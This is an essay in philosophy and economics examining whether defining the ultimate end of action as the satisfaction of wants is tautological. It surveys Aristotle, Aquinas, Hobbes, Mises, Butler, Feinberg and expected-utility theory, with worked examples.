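# Defining the Ultimate End as the Satisfaction of Wants: What the Definition Does and Does Not Establish

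## What the definition says and what its words mean

An ultimate end is something a person pursues for its own sake and not as a means to something else. Philosophers since antiquity have asked whether all human action has such an end and, if so, what it is. One answer is that the ultimate end of every action is the satisfaction of wants. Economists who describe people as maximising utility rely on something close to this answer, as do moral philosophers who judge a life by whether the person gets what they want. Critics object that the answer is circular or empty, while its defenders reply that nobody has a better one.

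Suppose a man goes to work on Monday morning to earn his pay. The pay covers the rent, the rent keeps the flat, and the flat gives him and his daughter a home. If someone asks what the home is for, he may have no answer except "because I want it". The pay, the rent and the flat are means because he pursues each for the sake of something else. An end is whatever a person pursues a means for. The home is his ultimate end in this chain because his reasons stop there.

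David Hume, in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, questioned an imaginary man in the same way. The man exercises for his health, and he wants health because sickness is painful, but he can give no reason for hating pain. He might also say that he needs health to work, works for money, and wants money for pleasure, but he can give no reason for wanting pleasure. Hume concluded that something must be desirable on its own account, because the chain of reasons cannot go on forever.

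Hume's chains end at particular things, avoiding pain and having pleasure. The working man's chain also ends at a particular thing, a home with his daughter. "Because I want it" does not add a further item. He could have said the same of the pay or the rent, and when he says it of the home he is only reporting that he has no further goal in view. The statement that the ultimate end is the satisfaction of wants can therefore be read in two ways. It may be a collective name for all the different things that people want for their own sakes. Or it may mean that satisfaction is itself a further goal, and that the man wants the home in order to have a want satisfied. The second reading is a much stronger claim, and if it covers every want it fails to identify any goal. The philosopher Joel Feinberg thought it vacuous, as Hauptli notes in *Hauptli's Supplement on Feinberg's "Psychological Egoism"*.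 If people desired only satisfaction, it would presumably be the satisfaction of their desires, but those would again be desires for satisfaction, so there would be nothing to satisfy.

### Wanting, and getting what one wants

The word "want" has a broad sense and a narrow one. In the broad sense, a want is any state that disposes a person to act to bring something about, including a sense of duty. In the narrow sense, people want only what attracts them. Chris Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, distinguishes the two senses and describes a case in which they differ. Two friends have one slice of pizza left, and both crave it. One gives it to the other, telling a white lie that he could not eat another thing. He craves the slice for the rest of the evening but would not change his choice, because he thinks it was right and selfless. He got what he most wanted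 in the broad sense, but went without the slice he wanted in the narrow sense.

Heathwood takes a stranger case from the philosopher Warren Quinn, in which a man has a want in the broad sense that involves no attraction. An odd inner state disposes him to turn on any radio he sees is off. Quinn could not see that this state gives the man any reason to turn on radios, yet it is hard to deny that it is a desire of a sort.

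The definition is easier to defend if "want" is taken in the broad sense, which covers any state that disposes a person to act. Every deliberate act comes from some such state, so it is very hard to find one that aims at anything other than satisfying a want. If "want" is taken in the narrow sense, the man who gives away the pizza is a counterexample. A defense of the definition in the broad sense therefore doesn't support conclusions about what attracts people, because those conclusions concern wants in the narrow sense.

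A want is satisfied when the wanted thing comes about, whether or not the person feels or knows it. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, gives this as the standard usage among philosophers who explain a good life by the fulfilment of desire. Felt satisfaction is the contentment that may or may not follow. Suppose a woman posts family photographs to her brother abroad because she wants him to have them. He receives them, but his reply is lost and she assumes the parcel was lost too. Her want is satisfied, but she doesn't feel content. If the parcel had been lost and a clerk had wrongly told her it had arrived, she would have felt content even though her want was not satisfied.

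In a lecture in the Gifford Archives, the Finnish philosopher G. H. von Wright calls the pleasure people feel at getting what they desire the pleasure of satisfaction. They feel it whether or not the thing itself gives them pleasure. He thought that it had played a great role, often an unspoken one, in psychological hedonism, the theory that people pursue only pleasure. Because people often feel pleased when they get what they wanted, it is easy to suppose that they wanted the feeling.

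### Four charges and how to test them

Critics of the definition make four different complaints, often together. An uncontroversial definition, "a bachelor is an unmarried man", helps to distinguish them.

One objection to the definition is that it yields only a tautology, a statement that is true because of what its words mean and so rules nothing out. G. E. Moore made this kind of objection to definitions of "good". One can test for a tautology by trying to describe a situation in which the statement would be false, without changing the meaning of any word. "Bachelors are unmarried" is a tautology because nobody can describe a married bachelor. "Bachelors die younger than husbands" is a substantive claim because someone could understand every word of it and still find it false.

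A circular definition uses the term it defines, directly or indirectly. Joan Robinson accused economists of defining "utility" this way. To test for circularity, we replace each word of the definition with its own definition until the original term reappears or only plain words remain. For example, "bachelor" is defined as "unmarried man", which becomes "man without a spouse", and the word "bachelor" does not reappear. So "bachelors are unmarried men" is a tautology, but the definition behind it is not circular. For wants, the phrase to check is "act so as to bring something about". If we can explain "so as to" only by saying that the person has the thing as an end, then the definition of the ultimate end is circular.

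Another complaint is that the claim is untestable, meaning that no observation could count against it. Even if this is so, it does not show that the claim is true by definition. Every tautology is untestable (no survey of bachelors could find a married one, for example), but so are some substantive claims. "An even number of people sneezed in Athens on the day Aristotle was born" may well be false, but nobody will ever find out.

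The last complaint concerns explanation. In Molière's comedy *The Imaginary Invalid*, a candidate for a medical degree explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. An explanation is empty to the extent that it gives no information beyond the fact it is meant to explain, and the candidate's gives almost none. Still, the statement that opium has this power is not a tautology, since chalk has no such power, and anyone can test it by comparing a dose of each. It also rules out the possibility that the patient fell asleep only because it was late. But it doesn't explain how opium causes sleep. "He is unmarried because he is a bachelor" is even emptier, whereas "he is unmarried because he is a monk" is a real explanation.

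None of this counts against the definition of "bachelor". A learner of English can use it to pick up the word, and nobody offers it as a discovery about men or as the reason some of them stay single. A problem would arise only if someone concluded from the definition alone that bachelors are lonely. Being true by definition is not in itself a fault, and any fault would lie in what people infer. Some defenders of the idea that all action aims at satisfying wants, including the economist Ludwig von Mises, have readily said that it holds whatever anyone observes.

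### The last end in Aristotle, Aquinas and Hobbes

Aristotle begins the *Nicomachean Ethics* by observing that some pursuits serve others. Bridle-making serves riding, and riding serves the general's art, whose end is victory. If people chose everything for the sake of something else, he argues, the process would go on to infinity and desire would be empty and vain. If there is some end that we desire for its own sake, and we desire everything else for its sake, it must be the chief good. This end must be final, meaning that people always choose it for itself and never for something else. It must also be self-sufficient, meaning that by itself it makes life desirable and lacking in nothing. Wealth fails because it is only useful for getting other things. People choose honour and pleasure for themselves, but also for the sake of happiness. Happiness (*eudaimonia*, living well and doing well)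 meets both conditions.

Aristotle says that calling happiness the chief good "seems a platitude" and that a clearer account is still needed. Most people agree on the word "happiness", he observes, but disagree about whether it is pleasure, wealth or honour. The same man will identify it with health when he is ill and with wealth when he is poor. Aristotle then argues from the function of human beings to the conclusion that their good is activity of soul in accordance with virtue. This conclusion is substantive, and a reader may reject it while accepting that happiness is the chief good.

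Even if every chain stops somewhere, they may not all stop at the same place. Vranas (2005), in *Aristotle on the Best Good*, counts Anscombe, Geach and Ackrill among those who accuse Aristotle of overlooking this, and defends him with a short proof. Suppose that people pursue everything for the sake of some one end, and that they also pursue some end for the sake of nothing else. These must be the same end, because anything other than the first is pursued for the sake of something else. The proof is valid, but its first supposition needs a separate argument. Vranas also finds a subtler gap, which affects Hume's reasoning as well. A chain can go round in a circle instead of running on forever. For example, a labourer may work to buy food, eat to keep up his strength, and keep up his strength in order to work.

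The satisfaction of wants is a tempting candidate for the single end because the phrase fits wherever a chain stops. Finnis (1985), in *Practical Reasoning, Human Goods and the End of Man*, attributes to Troels Engberg-Pedersen a reading of Aristotle on which happiness means little more than this. *Eudaimonia* is a purely formal concept of a state that involves the satisfaction of all desires and is the point of all choice. Aristotle leaves open at this stage what the state consists in, and even whether it is made up of one activity or several. Finnis thinks this explains why we can say that people choose honour or understanding for the sake of happiness too. One can still ask whether a life that contains any such good is fully satisfactory, and "happiness" names a life that is, whatever that life may turn out to be. The end is single because one description covers whatever satisfies it,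 which does not establish whether the things that fit the description have anything else in common.

Hardie (1965), in *The Final Good in Aristotle's Ethics*, thinks that Aristotle conflated two ideas. A dominant end is one supreme object, such as philosophy or fame, to which a person subordinates everything else. An inclusive end is "the orderly and harmonious gratification of desires", a second-order aim that takes in all the others. Hardie holds that Aristotle's explicit view was the dominant end, with philosophy as its object, but that he ought to have meant the inclusive one. Hardie thinks very few people live for a single object, and he mentions Disraeli's political ambition and Henry James's devotion to the novel as possible exceptions. The inclusive end is much closer to the satisfaction of wants, but it has more content than that phrase, since "orderly" requires a person to rank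 wants and to stop any one of them from frustrating the rest.

In the question of his *Summa Theologiae* headed *Man's Ultimate End*, the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas argues that an ultimate end must fulfil the whole of a person's appetite and leave nothing further to desire. He explicitly separates the concept of such an end from the thing in which someone looks for it. Everyone desires the fulfilment that the concept describes, but some seek it in riches and others in pleasure, much as everyone with a sense of taste enjoys what is sweet but one prefers wine and another honey. Aquinas says that the most complete good is the one that a person with well-disposed affections would desire, so he does not leave the matter to preference.

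Later in the *Summa*, Aquinas considers an older definition, that the blessed man is the one who has everything he desires. As Heathwood remarks, Aquinas speaks well of it but does not ultimately adopt a desire-based theory of the good life. He finds the definition sufficient if it counts only the desires that belong to human nature, because only the perfect good would satisfy them. He finds it defective if it includes whatever a person happens to judge desirable, since getting some of those things keeps a person from what he naturally wants. Restricting the definition to natural desires requires an independent view of what human beings naturally want, which the original definition seemed not to need.

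Thomas Hobbes gave up that independent view. In the chapter of *Leviathan* (1651) called *Of the Interior Beginnings of Voluntary Motions, Commonly Called the Passions*, he writes that each man calls good whatever he desires, and that nothing is good "simply and absolutely". But he does not make the satisfaction of desire the last end of life, since he denies, in the chapter *Of the Difference of Manners*, that there is any last end or greatest good of the kind that the old moral philosophers wrote about. He says that a man whose desires have ended can no more live than one whose senses have stopped, and that felicity is "a continual progress of the desire, from one object to another".

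Hobbes and Aquinas disagree less here than they seem to. Aquinas allows that ends may follow one another without limit where the link between them is only incidental. A man who eats his dinner and then wants a song did not eat for the sake of the song. His desires can succeed one another for as long as he lives, even though each chain of "what for?" is short. Hobbes most clearly rejects the idea of a state in which the mind is satisfied and at rest. He still gives everyone a general aim, to "assure forever the way of his future desire", and a defender of the definition may call this an ultimate end. But nobody ever finishes attaining it, and it is compatible with wanting almost anything.

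### Five claims that go beyond the definition

Writers have used the definition to support five claims, each of which could be false even if the definition is beyond dispute:

- about motives, that people do whatever they do for the sake of their own satisfaction, so that nobody acts purely from duty or for another person;
- about choice, that people rank their options consistently and take the one they rank highest, which economists describe as maximising utility, a number that is higher for whatever the person prefers;
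- about welfare, that a person's life goes well for that person to the extent that he or she gets what he or she wants;
- about what people ought to pursue, that the satisfaction of wants is worth pursuing as well as being what people do pursue;
- about the good of society, that the best arrangement is the one that satisfies the wants of its members most fully, which presupposes some way of adding one person's wants to another's.

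## How every action comes to count as satisfying a want

Many people have thought that the claim about motives, that people do everything they do for their own satisfaction, follows from something nobody could deny. They usually argue like this. A woman gives up her Saturday to paint an elderly neighbour's fence. Nobody forced her, so she must have wanted to do it. If she wanted to do it, then by doing it she satisfied a want, and that was her end. The same goes for anyone who acts deliberately, so every action aims at satisfying a want of the person who acts.

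The argument becomes true by definition when it moves from what she did to what she wanted. Suppose she dislikes painting, would much rather have gone to the coast, and painted the fence only because she had promised. In the narrow sense of "want", she did not want to paint it, so the inference fails. A defender will answer that she must have wanted to keep her promise, or she would have gone to the coast. But this uses "want" in the broad sense, which counts her sense of duty as a want. The defender can give the same answer about any deliberate act, because the only evidence he requires is the act itself. The claim excludes sneezes only because nobody counts them as actions.

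Saying that her end was to satisfy a want can then mean either that her end was simply the painted fence or the kept promise, or that she painted in order to have a want satisfied. Because the same words fit both, it is easy to prove the first, weaker claim and then assert the second, stronger one.

### Mises on action and uneasiness

Ludwig von Mises gave the fullest version of the construction in *Human Action* (1949). He wanted to base economics on praxeology, his name for a general science of action that would hold whatever people's goals. In the opening chapter, which the Mises Institute's *Acting Man* reproduces, he defines action as purposeful behaviour and contrasts it with reflexes. The definition is wide enough to include putting up with something one could change. It excludes merely wishing the rain would stop, because the person wishing does nothing to bring that about.

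Mises thinks people act only when they feel some uneasiness about how things are, imagine a better state of affairs, and expect that acting can remove or at least reduce the uneasiness. So a perfectly contented man would do nothing. Mises concludes that the ultimate goal of action "is always the satisfaction of the acting man's desire". In a later chapter of *Human Action*, he restates this negatively, saying that the end of any action, strictly speaking, "is always the relief from a felt uneasiness".

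Mises also concludes that the phrase "rational action" is redundant, like "unmarried bachelor." He argues that nobody can substitute his own value judgments for another person's, so it makes no sense to call someone's ultimate end irrational. A man who dies for his religion is no less rational than a man who wants food and a warm house. People do choose the wrong means, but Mises does not consider this irrational either. Doctors who once treated cancer with methods that later doctors rejected were doing their best with what they knew. For him, the opposite of action is a reflex. Calling people's actions rational in this sense therefore does not imply that they are prudent or well informed.

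This does not commit Mises to the view that people are selfish. He says that some people care only about their own condition, while others feel as much uneasiness about their neighbours' troubles as about their own wants. He uses "happiness" in "a purely formal sense" to mean whatever a person aims at, and he grants that this makes the claim that people aim only at happiness a tautology.

Mises denied that this made such statements worthless, comparing them to theorems in geometry. The concept of a right-angled triangle already contains Pythagoras's theorem, so the theorem is a tautology, yet nobody would say that it taught people nothing. He thought the concept of money likewise contains the quantity theory, which connects the amount of money with what it will buy, though economists failed many times before they worked this out.

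The comparison is sound up to a point, because a statement can follow from definitions without anyone having noticed. But the statement that every action aims at satisfying some desire of the actor is very close to the definition of action that Mises starts from, so a reader who has understood that definition has almost nothing left to work out.

Mises also made the much stronger claim that theorems about action are both certain and true of real actions, because action and reasoning come from the same source. Albert Einstein, by contrast, had said that the theorems of mathematics do not refer to reality in so far as they are certain. In *The Ultimate Foundation of Economic Science* (1962), Mises added that geometers may choose their axioms for convenience, but that nobody chooses the concept of action this way. He also held that we cannot even think its basic truths are false.

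*Austrian economics without extreme apriorism* (Linsbichler, 2019) quotes other economists who were unimpressed, including Paul Samuelson on the "exaggerated claims" that economists used to make for pure deduction, and Mark Blaug, who called Mises's method "cranky and idiosyncratic". It also quotes a more specific objection from a critic named Nelson. One economist had stated the starting principle as the claim that humans have goals and, in pursuing them, respond to perceived changes in their constraints. Nelson restated this in plain English as the claim that people who want something will try to do what they think will get it for them, and found it suspiciously close to a tautology.

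Linsbichler accepts the charge and defends praxeology anyway. He treats "man acts" as a convention for talking about people. We attribute goals and preferences to human beings and not to planets or door handles, and we can keep the convention as long as it is useful. No observation could contradict it. It is still a question of fact whether a particular piece of behaviour was an action and what the person preferred to what. If two people hand each other objects, an observer cannot deduce whether they are trading or taking part in a religious ceremony. Many of Mises's economic conclusions also depend on extra assumptions that could be false, such as that people find labour a burden.

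This is a reasonable defence of the vocabulary, but it gives up the certain knowledge of real things that Mises thought he had. We cannot conceive of an action without an aim, just as we cannot conceive of a married bachelor, because the definitions rule them out. His own comparison with geometry supports the critics. Pythagoras's theorem is certain for right-angled triangles on a flat surface, but a builder still has to measure the corner of a room to know whether it is a right angle.

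The phrase "felt uneasiness" raises a further difficulty. If uneasiness is a feeling, Mises has made a psychological claim that may well be false, since a man who whistles on his way home need not be relieving any discomfort. If it means only that the man would rather whistle than not, the word "felt" adds nothing. Mises intended the second, formal meaning, and he criticised earlier hedonists for not seeing that pleasure and pain are formal notions. But his wording suggests a feeling, and it reminded Golffing (1961), writing in *Partisan Review*, of Bentham's calculus of pleasure and pain and Freud's pleasure principle. In the eighteenth century, Francis Hutcheson had already objected to defining desire as uneasiness. He argued in *The Origin of Our Ideas of Virtue or Moral Good* that the two cannot be the same, because people speak of desiring to get rid of uneasiness.

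### Wants that follow from the act

A man goes shopping today because he will otherwise be hungry tomorrow. He is not hungry now, but the thought of an empty cupboard prompts him to go. It is correct to say that he wants to avoid being hungry tomorrow, but that leaves open whether this want explains why he went.

Thomas Nagel argued in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that the desire behind an act may not explain it. Pigden's *A Niggle at Nagel* quotes the key passage and examines its influence. Nagel distinguishes "motivated" desires, which people arrive at, roughly, by deliberation, from "unmotivated" desires, which deliberation starts from. He grants that a desire lies behind every act, but only in the sense that when someone intentionally pursues a goal, we can appropriately say he desires it. The desire "simply follows from the fact that these considerations motivate me". In the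 shopper's case, the thought of tomorrow's hunger moved him, and we inferred the want from that. Explaining his act by the want would be like explaining a team's win by saying that it scored more goals than its opponents.

Nagel's larger purpose was to argue that if a belief about a person's own future can move them without a separate desire, a belief about someone else's pain may do the same. The philosophers Philippa Foot and John McDowell endorsed his argument, and Jonathan Dancy extended it to all desires.

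Pigden thinks they were all mistaken. Nagel has shown that we can infer a desire from a man's acting for a certain reason, but it does not follow that the desire played no part in producing the act. It follows from the meaning of "sunburnt" that a sunburnt man has been in the sun, but the sun still burnt him. Pigden holds that our ordinary notion of desire is of a cause. On his view, the shopper may have gone out at the thought of an empty cupboard only because he already cared about going hungry.

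Pigden seems right that the inference alone cannot show that desires play no part in explaining action, though it cannot show that they do either. A defender of the definition can leave this dispute open, but has to say which kind of want the definition refers to. If a want is only something we ascribe to people because they acted, it is safe to say that every act satisfies a want, but the want explains the act no better than a sleep-inducing power explains why opium makes people sleep. If a want is a state that produces acts, it can explain them, but we need evidence for it besides the act. That evidence is often easy to find. If the shopper fills his cupboard whenever it runs low, and complains bitterly when he forgets, his dislike of hunger helps to explain today's trip.

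### From "my own want" to "my own satisfaction"

Psychological egoism is the theory that people can pursue only their own self-interest as an end. Psychological hedonism is the version that identifies this interest with pleasure. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism*, few major philosophers have explicitly held the general theory, though writers often attribute it to Hobbes and Bentham. Most philosophers reject it, largely because of arguments by Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century Anglican bishop.

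One argument for egoism starts from the construction that opened this section: whenever I act, I act on a want of my own, so I am always trying to satisfy my own wants, and therefore always seeking something for myself. Feinberg (1978), in *Psychological Egoism*, points out that the premise is a tautology, since nobody could act on a motive that was not his own. The egoist needs to show that everyone's motives are selfish, which is a factual claim that a tautology cannot establish. Whether an act is selfish depends on what the person is aiming at. A thief and a lifeguard both act on their own motives. If that were enough to make the lifeguard selfish, an unselfish act would have to be one that the person had no motive for doing. Lecture notes from MIT similarly distinguish the trivial thesis about whose desires a person acts on from the interesting thesis about what those desires are for.

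Butler, in *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel* (1726), had made much the same point. He allowed that someone could call every desire "self-love" because it belongs to the person who has it, and that no creature could then act from anything else. "But then this is not the language of mankind", he wrote, and if it were, we would have no words for the plain difference between a man who coolly works out what will be to his advantage and one who ruins himself to take revenge on an enemy or to save a friend. The example of revenge shows that the argument does not depend on a flattering view of human nature, since a man who destroys himself to hurt someone else is no more pursuing his own interest than a man who does so out of love.

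Egoists have also argued from what von Wright called the pleasure of satisfaction. Feinberg replies that even if people always felt this pleasure, it would not follow that they were aiming at it. He borrows an example from the psychologist William James: an ocean liner burns coal throughout its voyage, but that is not the purpose of the voyage.

Butler's best-known argument uses the pleasure of satisfying a want as evidence against hedonism. People enjoy eating food but not swallowing stones, and Butler explains this by saying that they have an appetite for food and none for stones. If they had no more appetite for one thing than for another, they could get no more enjoyment from one than from the other. So the enjoyment depends on a prior appetite for the food itself. That appetite cannot be just a desire for the enjoyment, because without the appetite there would be no enjoyment to want.

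Feinberg imagines a man without such appetites, Jones, who has no interest in knowledge, nature, art, sport, work or other people, and desires only his own happiness. Feinberg thinks Jones is bound to be miserable. He also applies Butler's argument to a possibly apocryphal story about Abraham Lincoln. Lincoln had been telling a fellow passenger on a coach that all good deeds are selfish, then stopped the coach to pull some piglets out of the mud while their mother squealed on the bank. When the passenger asked where the selfishness came in, Lincoln said he would have had no peace of mind all day if he had left them there. Feinberg replies that if Lincoln had cared nothing for the pigs, rescuing them would have brought him no peace. His peace of mind came from getting something else he wanted, the pigs' safety.

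Feinberg's conclusion about Lincoln is plausible, but his argument does not prove it. A smoke alarm can ruin a man's peace of mind, and he will feel relief when he stops it, but he has no concern for the alarm. Perhaps the squealing affected Lincoln in the same way. Hutcheson had described a test that separates concern for someone else from a wish to end one's own discomfort. Suppose a friend of yours is in great distress, and God offers either to relieve his misery or to erase all your memory of him. Either would end your own pain, so if that were all you wanted, you would accept one as readily as the other. Hutcheson expects his readers to find that they would not. Someone troubled only by the noise of an alarm would be happy to forget about it.

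Butler's argument also applies only to the satisfaction of getting what one wanted, and not every pleasure is of this kind. Feinberg distinguishes satisfaction from pleasant sensations such as the warmth of the sun, and a person could enjoy those without having wanted them beforehand. The argument doesn't refute every form of egoism either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers someone who benefits from playing hockey only because she wants to play it for its own sake. An egoist can accept this and say that her welfare consists at least partly in getting such things for herself. Butler's argument does count against the claim that felt satisfaction is the only thing anyone wants for its own sake.

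An egoist may instead say that people deceive themselves about their motives. On this view, the lifeguard believes she wants to save the swimmer but really wants to be admired. Feinberg conceded that this argument contains no logical mistake, since people do often hide their motives from themselves. But it does not follow that everyone always does, and he thought nobody had produced the evidence for so sweeping a conclusion. In this form, egoism is a substantive claim about human psychology, and the definition does not support it.

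### A parent who will not be there

A mother with a few weeks to live changes her will so that her savings will pay for her son's education. She wants him to thrive, and nearly all the thriving she has in mind will happen after her death. She does not believe in an afterlife. If he thrives, her want will be satisfied, though she will never know it.

The construction applies to her. She acts deliberately, so in the broad sense she wants something, and her act aims to satisfy a want of her own. But it doesn't follow that she is seeking a feeling of satisfaction for herself. She can't be seeking the contentment of seeing her son do well, because she won't be alive to feel it.

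An egoist could say that the mother wants something she can have now, the comfort of believing that her son will be all right. Perhaps some parents do want only that. We can test whether she does by supposing that she must choose between two outcomes and will immediately forget choosing. In one, the will is valid, but a lawyer's mistake leaves her believing that her son will get nothing. In the other, the will is invalid and her son gets nothing, but she dies believing that he is safe. If she wants only comfort, she should choose the invalid will, but it is hard to believe that many parents would.

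Hutcheson used a similar case, in which God is about to annihilate a good man, who must decide at the last instant whether his children will be happy or miserable afterwards. Hutcheson asked whether the man would care any less about their happiness than he had earlier in his life. If he wanted his children to be happy only for the pleasure it gave him, he should hardly care at all, since he would have at most a few minutes of pleasure left to gain.

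An egoist can still reply that the mother would choose the valid will to escape a pang of guilt at the moment of choosing. So brief a pang seems unlikely to explain so strong a concern, but neither a thought experiment nor the definition can settle what moves actual parents. Choosing the valid will would satisfy her want for her son to thrive, and choosing the invalid one would satisfy her want for comfort. Both count equally as satisfying a want of hers, so the definition specifies whose want is satisfied but not what she wants.

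## How decision theory builds utility from preferences

The claim about choice is that people maximise utility. In *Economic Philosophy* (1962), the Cambridge economist Joan Robinson called utility a concept of "impregnable circularity". She complained that economists describe utility as the quality in goods that makes people want to buy them, and then treat people's desire to buy the goods as proof that the goods have utility.

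Suppose a woman buys pears from a stall where apples cost the same. An economist explains that pears have more utility for her, and when someone asks how he knows, he points out that she bought them. Robinson is right about this economist, who offers utility as the cause of a choice when the choice is his only evidence for it. The game theorist Ken Binmore calls this the causal utility fallacy. The definition is not circular, since the word "utility" does not reappear when we replace it with "the quality that makes people want to buy a thing". But with that replacement, the economist's explanation becomes "she bought the pears because they had the quality that made her want to buy them", which is as empty as the candidate's remark about opium.

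The charge fails once the economist has other evidence. If the woman has bought pears every Saturday for a year, even when they cost more than apples, he can predict what she will buy next Saturday, and he may turn out to be wrong. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern answered a similar complaint in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), eighteen years before Robinson made hers. They granted that utility is at first only a definition, but said that the same is true of force and mass in physics, and that experience can test such notions only through the theories built with them. This is a good reply only if the theory built with utility rules something out.

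### From pleasure to ranking

"Utility" used to mean a quantity of satisfaction. In 1738, as Buchak recounts in *Decision Theory*, Daniel Bernoulli observed that extra money brings a person less satisfaction the more he already has. He proposed that the utility of a person's wealth is its logarithm, so that doubling it adds the same amount of utility whether he starts with a hundred ducats or a hundred thousand. A sensible gambler would then choose the bet with the highest expected utility, which may not be the one with the highest expected winnings. This theory is not circular, because satisfaction is distinct from choice, but nobody knew how to measure satisfaction.

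Later economists largely agreed that people choose in pursuit of pleasure and prefer whatever yields more of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), Irving Fisher criticised this approach in 1892 and Vilfredo Pareto in 1909. Pareto argued that since nobody could measure pleasure accurately, social scientists should say only which of two things a person prefers, not by how much. Preference then became the basic notion, and utility became a way of recording it.

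In 1934 John Hicks and R. G. D. Allen tried to remove quantities of utility from economics, though they still thought of preferences as evaluations in people's minds. Four years later Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by what people choose, without reference to their minds. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, describes how others carried out this programme, known as revealed preference. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker showed that conditions on observable choices alone have the same consequences for what people buy as the theory of preferences. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite record of someone's choices.

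In "Truth and Probability", written in 1926, the philosopher Frank Ramsey had avoided relying on pleasure in a different way. He stipulated that "good" would have no ethical meaning and would stand only for what a person desires, whether that is the person's own pleasure, someone else's pleasure or anything else. Under this definition, saying that people pursue what is good for them means only that they pursue what they want. But Ramsey also had a theory of action, which was that people do what they think is most likely to get them what they desire. He did not think this theory was true by definition. He considered it a useful approximation that could not be made to fit all the facts.

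### Putting numbers on a ranking

Suppose a woman in a café can order tea, coffee or water. We can write A ≼ B to mean that she ranks B at least as high as A. Her ranking is complete if, for any two options, either A ≼ B or B ≼ A. It is transitive if A ≼ C whenever A ≼ B and B ≼ C. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), if the options are finite in number, we can find a utility function u such that

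u(A) ≤ u(B) exactly when A ≼ B

if and only if the ranking is complete and transitive. This is the simplest representation theorem, a proof that we can describe preferences of a certain kind as maximising some utility function.

We can prove this by giving each option a number equal to how many options she ranks strictly below it. If tea is her favourite and water her least favourite, water gets 0, coffee gets 1 and tea gets 2. If she ranks B above A, then by transitivity everything below A is also below B. A is below B too, so B gets a higher number than A. Options that she ranks equally get the same number. The theorem also holds in the other direction, because the ordering of numbers is complete and transitive. If she preferred tea to coffee, coffee to water, and water to tea, she would have no utility function, because tea would need a higher number than itself.

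The numbers 2, 1 and 0 record only the order. We could replace them with 100, 99 and −8 without saying anything different about her, so it means nothing to say that tea has twice the utility of coffee. Economists who accepted Pareto's argument thought utility numbers could represent nothing more than order. But many choices are gambles, and we cannot work out from the order alone how a person will rank gambles. By the early 1940s, according to Moscati's *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility*, few economists still supported the theory that people maximise expected utility. The theory began to regain support when von Neumann and Morgenstern based it on preferences.

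They looked at how a person ranks lotteries. Write {pA, (1−p)B} for a lottery that gives A with probability p and otherwise B, and A ~ B to mean that the person ranks A and B equally. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result requires completeness and transitivity, now for lotteries as well as sure things, and two further conditions:

- **Continuity.** If A ≼ B ≼ C, there is some probability p for which {pA, (1−p)C} ~ B.
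- **Independence.** If A ≼ B, then {pA, (1−p)C} ≼ {pB, (1−p)C} for any C and any p.

The theorem also assumes that a person cares only about the overall chance of each prize, so a lottery whose prizes are tickets for a second lottery is no better or worse to them than a single lottery with the same overall chances.

Continuity means that nothing is so bad that a person would refuse every gamble that might lead to it, however small the chance. Many people object that they would never risk their lives for ten dollars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that they would cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill, even though crossing carries a tiny risk of death. Independence requires a person to ignore whatever two lotteries have in common when choosing between them. If she prefers coffee to water, she should prefer an even chance of coffee or tea to an even chance of water or tea.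 Many people violate this seemingly harmless rule in a pair of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais described in 1953.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences meet all these conditions if and only if we can give each outcome O a utility u(O) so that she ranks lotteries by their expected utility. To calculate the expected utility of a lottery, we multiply the utility of each prize by its probability and add the results:

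EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + …

The utilities are fixed except for the choice of a zero and a unit. If u represents her preferences, so does any function a·u + b in which a is positive, and no other function does. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. They assign different numbers to the same temperatures, but if one gap between temperatures is larger than another in Celsius, it is also larger in Fahrenheit.

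### Tea, coffee and water

We can choose the zero and the unit, so we give tea a utility of 1 and water a utility of 0. We ask the woman to compare a coffee with a ticket that has some chance of winning tea and otherwise gets her water. If she prefers the coffee when the chance is 0.6 and the ticket when it is 0.8, we try values in between. Suppose that at 0.7 she doesn't mind which she gets. The ticket has an expected utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, so coffee must also have a utility of 0.7.

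Up to this point she could hardly have contradicted the theory. If she had named a chance of 0.4, we would have given coffee a utility of 0.4. Now we offer her a choice between an even chance of tea or coffee and a 0.8 chance of tea, with water otherwise. Their expected utilities are:

- an even chance of tea or coffee: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85
- a 0.8 chance of tea, otherwise water: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8

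The theory therefore requires her to prefer the even chance of tea or coffee. If she takes the 0.8 chance of tea instead, we cannot make her choice fit the theory by changing the utility of coffee, because her earlier answer fixed it. We would have to say that she had changed her mind, that the drinks differed in some way we had left out of their descriptions, or that she does not maximise expected utility.

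We can find her mistake without mentioning utility. She said that coffee is as good as a 0.7 chance of tea. By independence, we can replace the coffee in the gamble with that chance without making the gamble better or worse. An even chance of tea or coffee is then as good as a 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85 chance of tea, with water otherwise. Someone who prefers tea to water should prefer a 0.85 chance of tea to a 0.8 chance. So if she takes the 0.8 chance, her preferences violate at least one of the conditions.

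The example also shows why the order of the drinks was not enough. If coffee had a utility of 0.4, she would still rank tea first, coffee second and water last. But an even chance of tea or coffee would have an expected utility of 0.7, so the theory would require her to take the 0.8 chance of tea.

We found her utilities by assuming that she ranks lotteries by expected utility, which may seem suspicious. Wolfgang Schwarz defends the procedure in his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. To measure anything we cannot observe directly, we have to assume some connection between it and things we can observe. When we read a temperature from a column of mercury, for instance, we rely on mercury expanding as it warms. Schwarz adds that the method can fail, because no utility function fits a person whose preferences violate the conditions. Von Neumann and Morgenstern said that they had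 practically defined utility as the thing for which it is legitimate to take expected values, but this definition does not guarantee that a given person has any such thing.

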